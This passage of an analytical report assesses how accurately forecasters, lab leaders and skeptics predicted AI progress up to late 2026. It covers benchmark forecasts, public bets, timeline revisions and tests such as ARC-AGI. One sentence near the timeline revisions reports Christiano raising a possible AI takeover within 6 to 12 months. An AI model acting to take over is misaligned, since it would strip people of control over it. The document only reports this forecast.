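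People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later. This fits the finding from the 2022 tournament that short-run accuracy doesn't predict long-run views. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put human-level AI on track for 2030. That inference assumes that high benchmark scores lead to human-level AI, which many skeptics dispute.

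### When panels expected too much

Panels have also overestimated AI progress, especially outside benchmarks. In a tournament that Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned from Metaculus, 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices. These errors roughly canceled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall, but when forecasters overestimated, they usually did so by a wide margin.

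Scores rose quickly while other signs of progress lagged, which seems to support diffusion skeptics like Narayanan and Kapoor. But some of those other signs had little to do with AI's effects. The computing questions included the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers depends heavily on conference deadlines.

LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. However, most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

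Benchmark forecasts can also be too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast of 15 forecasters was 65.7%, and the outcome was 40.7%. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to beat the best human players at StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020, and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. Alexander found that AI had done none of these when he checked. Folding laundry resembles the physical work in Yann LeCun's argument, but researchers also seem to have misjudged the two video games, which need no robot.

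### Why the forecasts missed

One common mistake is to think about benchmark progress in percentage points. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. If a model's underlying ability improves steadily, its score y may follow a straight line on the log-odds scale:

x = ln(y / (1 − y))

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd says he used to treat it more like going from 10% to 12%, which made his early forecasts too low.

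FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 had used the previous year's progress to predict the score nine months later.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Extending percentage points | Extending log-odds | Actual score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24%, with o3 | 53% | 55% | 94% |

Using log-odds improves the forecast a lot from the lower starting score but very little from the higher one. The forecaster also has to decide whether o3's jump was part of the trend or a one-time gain.

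S-curves can also lead forecasters to expect too much. Some respondents predicted a score near 90% on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that scores rise fast in the middle of the curve. The score stopped at 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained this, but OpenAI later said that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Flawed scoring can make a benchmark level off while models are still improving.

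Forecasters must also choose which past trend to extend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued.

Another source of error is leaving out ways that AI might improve. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed several advances that could raise the best MATH score over the next year and estimated that they would plausibly add 14 points. The score rose by 18. Most of the listed advances happened, though Steinhardt had expected only some to. The list also left out the extra data that developers would use to train larger models. The forecast was still good, because Steinhardt had allowed for a wide range of results.

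Many forecasters' ranges are too narrow. Steinhardt and the tournament's experts both had median forecasts of about 80% for the best MATH score in 2024. Steinhardt gave a 5% chance of a score above 97.5%, and the experts gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance of a score above 97.5% and a 15% chance of one above 95%. They gave a 25% chance to the range of high scores that the superforecasters had given a 5% chance.

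The way a site collects forecasts can make this worse. In 2021, forecasters on the site Hypermind predicted a best MATH score of 12.7% for June 2022, and AI reached 50.3%. One participant recalled that Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, and displayed current scores, which may have kept forecasts low.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away to find out who forecasts AI best. An organizer could also show participants past scores on both scales before they answer and let them enter ranges as wide as they like.

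## How the named advocates and skeptics have done, and their bets

Panels give numerical answers to fixed questions, so their answers are fairly easy to score. The best-known people in the paradigm dispute mostly make claims in interviews and blog posts, often without a probability or a clear test. Their records are still worth checking because audiences trust or dismiss them partly based on their past predictions.

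### How to score people who seldom give probabilities

Jessica Taylor grades public AI predictions every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor found that most claims about 2025 had overestimated AI. Taylor also warned of a selection effect, because people who make striking claims about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from it. A scorer can reduce this problem by working in the following order.

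1. Choose the people and the period first, with similar numbers from each side, and then collect every dated claim they made. A scorer who starts from famous failures will find a lot of failure.

2. Copy the exact words, hedges included. Gary Marcus wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations of major AI companies began to fall. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion that year, but his sentence isn't strictly false.

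3. Ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to write the test for each claim. If the words allow two readings, write a strict test and a loose one, and report both results.

4. Mark claims that nobody can test as unscorable, and publish how many each person made. Otherwise people can protect their records by staying vague. It helps to write out the opposite of a claim. If a judge could reasonably call both versions true, the claim is unscorable.

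5. Record the verdict at the deadline and also how late the event was, if it came at all. If an advocate gets partial credit for being right a year late, a skeptic should too.

6. Ask what the other side would have predicted. If both sides expected the same thing, its likelihood ratio is about 1, and being right about it earns nothing in this dispute.

The table applies strict tests to a small sample of claims.

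| Who | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | False |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False for the industry as a whole |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | False |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | False (74.5%) |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | End of 2025 | True (about $20 billion) |
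| Gary Marcus | No AGI | End of 2025 | True |
| Gary Marcus | No system does more than four of ten set tasks | End of 2025 | True |
| Gary Marcus | Agents stay unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | True |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI is about a decade away | Mid-2030s | Open |
| Richard Sutton | Language models lose their place at the leading edge | About 2035 | Open |

The skeptics have done better than the advocates, but nearly all the claims that can be graded so far are about 2025, and all the skeptics' graded claims come from Marcus.

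### The scaling side's dates

Whether Amodei's forecast came true depends on the test. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor called this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Amodei defends the forecast by saying it came true at Anthropic and some other firms. It clearly failed under a strict test that covers every firm and sets a September 2025 deadline, but it passed under a loose one that covers leading AI firms and sets a deadline in early 2026.

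A bigger claim can soon be checked. In 2025, Anthropic expected that systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, able to work on their own for days or weeks and to connect with the physical world. Anyone who wants to grade that claim should decide now what "most disciplines" means.

Musk keeps moving his dates for superhuman AI. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure". On August 31, 2026, he said AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk quietly pushed back the date. The predicted wait has barely changed, from about 20 months in 2024 to 16 in 2026. AI researchers in earlier surveys similarly seemed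 to place many milestones a comfortable number of years away.

Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. That prediction can be scored once people agree on a definition of AGI. In September 2026 he made a statement that can't be scored, saying that a year earlier he hadn't thought we would be on a short path to superintelligence, but that now "it may happen".

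*AI 2027* is much easier to judge because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the predicted 13.

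Other measures did much better, and the overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gave a pace of 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures and chose about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Todd cites their later estimate of 70% to 90%.

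In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those months become about 32 and 51, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The authors were grading themselves, and some of the grades depend on choices others might make differently. The length of the longest coding tasks AI could do was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. AI's effect on the speed of software research looked well behind the forecast, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

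Progress can also be slower than the scenario without being slower than its authors forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median was already 2028, and other members of the team expected it later. The post suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore roughly what the team as a whole should have expected.

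None of this shows that the authors are right about where AI is heading. A paradigm skeptic could accept that AI has progressed at 90% of the predicted speed and still expect it to stop short of AGI.

### The skeptics' record

Marcus publishes lists of predictions for the year ahead. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* lists 17 predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. He counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*.

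That is an impressive score, but he graded it himself, and the predictions weren't very risky. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the United States or the modest profits of AI companies. Only about seven concern what AI can do. The 2022 forecasting tournament showed that a forecast of no change can be hard to beat, and much of this list consists of such forecasts.

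**Agents in 2025.** Marcus was right that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable except in narrow uses. Programming was the exception. Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by February 2026. Newport points out in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that no other kind of work got an equivalent tool, and describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

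Altman and Salesforce's chief executive, who had promised a "digital labor revolution", were wrong about this. But the result doesn't favor Marcus over *AI 2027*, which also predicted that the agents of 2025 would struggle to find users and be unreliable in practice, while coding agents began to change programming.

**Limits of pretraining.** Marcus has said since 2022 that pure scaling of language models would eventually run out, and he sees comments from industry insiders in late 2024 as confirmation. People on the other side of the argument have given him some support. Ryan Greenblatt, who expects AI to automate AI research fairly soon, wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that pretraining seemed to be yielding weaker returns than before. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no company had done a training run substantially larger than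 the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they were very unsure.

So the claim holds up well for 2025, but "eventually" is open-ended, and the slowdown may not have been permanent. In 2026, Greenblatt expected a large increase in training computation, probably mostly for pretraining, and thought it would be worthwhile.

**Reasoning models and tools.** Both camps say that reasoning models and tool-using agents prove them right. A scorer can look at what people wrote beforehand, but can't settle the dispute by deciding what to call the new systems. Marcus predicted with medium confidence that neurosymbolic AI would become "much more prominent" in 2025, and later wrote that it was starting to rise. His prediction can't be scored without an agreed list of what counts as neurosymbolic. Todd made a rival claim in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, run-time computation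 and agent software would all keep improving AI through 2028. He thinks they have so far, and a scorer could test each of the four separately.

Marcus's most informative prediction was one of the two he was least confident in. He thought models might be good at tasks with plenty of high-quality synthetic data but only slightly better than GPT-4 at others. Greenblatt later found a similar unevenness. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that AI could handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's test suite if they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He had expected a factor of about four. He also found that AI's judgment was still poor in many fields and improving more slowly than its other abilities.

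Marcus treats language models' uneven ability as a sign that they lack something essential. Greenblatt took it as a reason to expect automated AI research sooner, because fast progress on checkable tasks may speed up progress on the rest. They disagree more about how much of AI research is checkable than about the facts.

Marcus's clearest miss is in mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Todd reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and four months after that, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. These results make "fantasy" the wrong word, though a strict grader could object that a world-class mathematician also chooses problems and builds theories.

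**LeCun and Sutton.** Many of LeCun's claims are about what language models can't do in principle, and these usually have no date. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said a model couldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, because nobody bothers to write that down. Later language models answered such questions easily. LeCun can reply that describing the physical world isn't the same as understanding it, and robotics offers some support for this. But that would make his original example a bad test, and a fair scorer has to count it as a miss before moving on to a better one.

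Sutton said in 2025 that language models wouldn't be "representative of the leading edge of AI for more than a decade". This could mean that they will stop being the leading edge within a decade, or that they already have and won't be again for at least a decade. Taylor files the claim under 2035, which fits the first reading. The claim already looks wrong on the second reading. Sutton's supporters and critics should ask him which he meant before hindsight can influence his answer.

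### Why two scorecards disagree

Two scorecards from the fall of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In October, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He found superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic, AI experts somewhat less so, and company leaders slightly too optimistic. In September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one of five settled forecasts as true.

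The two cover different kinds of claims. The Ledger collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions". All five of its settled claims are that AI will do something dramatic by a certain date, so they could prove too optimistic but hardly too cautious. The four misses came from Musk, Amodei, Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, who claimed in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The Ledger's only claim from a leading paradigm skeptic is LeCun's, which is still open.

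Todd relied mostly on numerical forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue from people who had all answered the same questions. These forecasts can be too high or too low, but many were for the end of 2026 or for 2030. As with LEAP's early results, the ones that were too low can be identified first, which biases the sample toward his conclusion. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* covers questions that had reached their deadline, and the median forecasts for those were close on most benchmarks.

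The errors also differ in subject. Three of the Ledger's four misses are about AI changing work or exceeding every human, while Todd's clearest underestimates are about test scores, mathematics and revenue. Open Philanthropy saw a similar split in the tournament it commissioned from Metaculus.

Todd and the Ledger also treat late predictions differently. Todd suggests that if a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will probably happen in six to 18. By that rule, Amodei's prediction about code was late, which is a small error, while the Ledger's rule counts it as wrong.

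Even if the five were a random sample, one success would be very little evidence, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The list also changes quickly. On August 15, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had 12 claims, one of which was "on track". Three weeks later it had 11, and three were on track.

### The Olympiad bet

The Ledger's one success comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers known for their work on AI risk. They had argued for years about whether AI would improve in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or more smoothly. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold under competition conditions at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

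In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems. It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold-medal cutoff, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

The Ledger marks this as a "hit", as though Yudkowsky had predicted a gold medal. He had only given it at least a 16% chance, compared with Christiano's 8%. The gold medal therefore favors Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of at least 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give his view at least a 67% chance of being the better guide. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favor would have been only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1.

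The result is weak evidence in the paradigm dispute, because neither man's forecast depended on the current paradigm being insufficient. It does count against the view that systems built around language models couldn't produce original proofs at that level. LeCun has since conceded that AI can prove theorems, so the result no longer bears on his main objection.

### The bet on ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a more ambitious bet on December 30, 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

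| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert |
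| The very best humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

Even if AI does everything in the first two rows, Brundage still needs two of the last four. The proof task is probably the most promising, but a later amendment requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. For the second task, he might argue that the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are Nobel-caliber science. If the judges disagree, he needs AI to write a great book or screenplay with little or no human help.

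**What counts.** The two men choose the judges together and give them broad discretion. The judges are to decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task can count even if nobody has tried it. This is fair to Brundage, because companies have little reason to build a system for every task, but it means the judges must estimate what AI could have done. The systems may be adapted somewhat to each task, but they can't be ten completely separate systems.

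If Brundage loses the bet, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Brundage therefore needs at least about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even. Marcus needs only about 9%, so we can infer almost nothing about his confidence from his acceptance, as both men warn.

The stakes are also lower than they look. Each man has promised to donate his share whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charity.

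Outsiders favored Marcus from the start. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. Someone at Brundage's break-even point would have given him about 9%. If Marcus wins, the likelihood ratio will favor the Metaculus forecasters by 0.83 / 0.09, or about 9. If Brundage wins, it will favor the person at break-even by about 5.

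The bet is still open. At the end of 2025, Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten tasks. In September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero", though he has a stake in the outcome. The judges haven't ruled on any of the tasks. The two men could learn a good deal by asking the judges now for a provisional verdict on each one.

The bet can show how general AI has become, since both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But because any kind of AI counts, the result can't show whether the current paradigm is sufficient. If a language model with a large symbolic component did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose the bet but would probably still claim that he was right about the paradigm. If AI did only seven, that would show that AI that general hadn't arrived by 2027, but it wouldn't rule out its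 arrival by 2030. The two men also left out robotics, so the result has little bearing on LeCun's case.

Some bettors use a simpler design, in which they agree on one person whose opinion will settle the bet. Michael Druggan has bet another X user $1,000 at even odds on whether the mathematician Daniel Litt will say, on the last day of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research.

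Other bets never happen. In April 2024, Marcus offered Musk $1 million that AI wouldn't be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus says in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't respond then, or when Marcus challenged his new date in 2026.

### How forecasters changed their dates

A forecaster's revisions can be as informative as the original forecast, provided the milestone stays the same. The *AI 2027* team's revisions are harder to interpret because the team now uses three milestones. An automated coder would let an AI company do without human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher would let it do without human researchers as well. A top-expert-dominating AI would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

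| Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder, median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated coder, median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Greenblatt | AI research fully automated by the end of 2028 | 25% (start of 2025) | 15% (after GPT-5 in 2025) |
| Greenblatt | The same | 15% | Just under 30% (2026) |

The *AI 2027* team pushed its dates back in 2025, partly because it rebuilt its model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the old version did. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with AI research before full automation. Greenblatt pushed his dates back because he had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress in 2025, but he saw only fairly steady gains.

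Earlier in 2026, new models kept METR's time horizons growing quickly, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his bar for an automated coder from reliably completing three-year tasks to one-year tasks. Greenblatt said much the same about the new models, and added that he had underestimated how far AI could get by repeatedly testing and fixing its own work.

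The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model run had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

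This revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup between 1.3 and 3. The 1.7 figure is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8, and the same calculation with 1.3 gives only 1.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have revised their views months earlier, since the companies had already described their own pace.

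Christiano, who had expected slower progress than Yudkowsky did in their Olympiad bet, also spoke that month of very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced his change of mind on November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. That reasoning holds only if progress in a field where computers can check the answers carries over to fields where they can't. Marcus and Greenblatt disagree about much the same question.

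The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later in November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2025, he had given about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. He said that simply extrapolating AI revenue growth would lead to that outcome, but only if growth didn't slow down. Because his forecast depends on the economy as well as on what models can do, a run of new theorems gives him less reason to change it than it gave Patel.

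Reversing direction, as Greenblatt and *AI 2027* did, isn't by itself a sign of bad forecasting. A rough test for overreaction uses the uncertainty of a forecast p, defined as p(1 − p). A consistent forecaster's squared changes should, on average, add up to the fall in this uncertainty. Greenblatt's two squared changes add up to 0.10² + 0.15² ≈ 0.03, but his uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21. One person's path proves nothing, but if many forecasters showed this pattern over many questions, they would probably be reacting too strongly to news.

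The next big test of these records comes at the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Suppose Marcus's prediction means a 5% chance of such an AI by then, and use 50% for Lifland and colleagues. If it arrives, the likelihood ratio will be 10 to 1 against Marcus, and if it doesn't, about 2 to 1 in his favor. A government or industry pause would void the comparison, because Lifland and colleagues assume there won't be one.

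## Testing the limits that skeptics say the current paradigm has

Testing the abilities that skeptics say the current paradigm can't produce gives more direct evidence about whether it is sufficient than a forecaster's record does. Skeptics have named limits on solving unfamiliar problems, having original ideas, learning after release, learning from little data, understanding the physical world and doing ordinary tasks reliably. Since 2025, AI has passed hard tests of solving unfamiliar problems and has solved famous open problems in mathematics. For several of the other limits, nobody has yet built a test that both sides accept.

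### What makes a test discriminate

An impressive result does little to settle the dispute if both sides expected it, or if a developer could have achieved it by training for the test. A test that can distinguish between the two positions meets four conditions.

1. Both sides state the probability of a pass before anyone runs the test.
2. Their probabilities are far apart.
3. Narrow preparation isn't enough to pass. The organizers keep the tasks secret and vary them so much that practice on thousands of similar ones helps little.
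4. Any system that passes falls clearly inside or outside the agreed boundary of the paradigm, and the judge knows enough about how it works to tell.

The third condition matters more for passes than for failures. Suppose a defender of scaling gives current methods a 60% chance of producing some general ability by 2028, and a skeptic gives them 10%. If only a system with that ability can pass the test, a pass favors scaling by 6 to 1. Now suppose that a system without the ability still has a chance c of passing because its developer trained it on similar tasks. If v is the chance that the ability is there, then:

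P(pass) = v + (1 − v) × c

With c at 50%, the defender expects a pass with 80% probability and the skeptic with 55%, so the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 6 to about 1.5. The chance of a failure is (1 − v) × (1 − c), so c cancels out when we divide the skeptic's figure by the defender's. A failure favors the skeptic by a factor of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, however easy the test is to train for.

The best-known tests of these limits don't fully meet the first condition, because nobody recorded both sides' probabilities. A judge has to infer each side's expectations from what its members wrote at the time.

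### The "Illusion of Thinking" exchange

People argued about the rules of one 2025 test after seeing the result. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty the researchers could raise gradually. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

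Reasoning models had no advantage over ordinary language models on the easiest puzzles, did better on harder ones, and then failed completely, as did the ordinary models. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Gary Marcus headed his post on the study *A knockout blow for LLMs?*

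Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that the models lacked the space to write out the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions, and reported that they could solve fifteen disks when allowed to write a short program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible.

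The token limit can explain failures only on tall stacks. At roughly ten tokens (word fragments) per move, fifteen disks need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 available. Ten disks need only about 10,000, but the models were already failing at that height.

A small, constant error rate could explain more of the failures. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and a single mistake ruins the solution, it solves seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and fifteen disks almost never. On a chart this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the model is equally good at every move. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

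Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, also in 2025, and found that each side had been right about one. Once they removed the impossible cases, models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travelers. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could answer in stages.

That November, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system chose each move by a vote among repeated calls to a small language model, and ordinary software passed the position to the next step. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result shows that a language model can reliably carry out a very long procedure with the right software around it, but not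 that the model could have found the procedure.

The two sides could have avoided most of this argument by deciding beforehand whether a program counts as a solution and how much outside software a system may use. A trial run with people, or with a simple search program, would have exposed the impossible puzzles.

### Unfamiliar problems

François Chollet has argued since 2019 that skill at a practiced task isn't intelligence, because enough practice or data can produce that skill. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills instead. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

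According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it without training. That makes the puzzles fair, though it doesn't mean an average person would solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan how to reach the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

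| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3% (o3) | | |
| December 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | | |
| March 2026 | | Under 1% (best models) | |
| September 2026 | | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The first figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues, the second from ARC Prize, and the March figure from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

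Specialized systems have also mastered ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this year's winning contest entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% last year. Entrants build their systems for these puzzles, and the systems must be able to run offline. Because narrow preparation can produce a high score on ARC-AGI-2, such a score is weaker evidence of general ability than it seemed in 2025.

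ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence because the format was new and scores rose within six months. But a contest entry has reached 72.56% on that test too, so the same thing may be happening to it.

In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it uses memory features that its developer designed, which carry its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize reports the two setups' scores separately because they measure different things.

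The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggest that memory accounts for nearly all of the difference. In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level, even with no extra reasoning. On games it solved in both setups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one.

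The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. "Harness" means the software around a model. The criticism is only partly fair, because these memory features contain no clues about the games, so the ability to work out the rules must come from the model. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that its software produced a similar jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. Anyone comparing such figures should check that both come from the secret games, since developers can study the public ones.

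Whether the adapted score counts depends on how the two sides defined the paradigm. If their definition includes agent software, GPT-6.2 Astra passed within the paradigm. If it covers only the model, the relevant score is 70.3%, still far above any system's score in March.

Astra's methods make it hard to dismiss the result as memorization. When it could run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, added rules for combat, modeled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Marcus suspects it will still have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that the games are a narrow test, since their rules never vary at random and each has a fixed goal. The general claim that language models can't solve unfamiliar problems is no longer tenable, but whether they can solve messy problems without fixed rules is still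 an open question.

### Original ideas

Critics have long complained that language models only recombine what people have already written. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because the answers can't be in the training data and computers can check many of the proofs.

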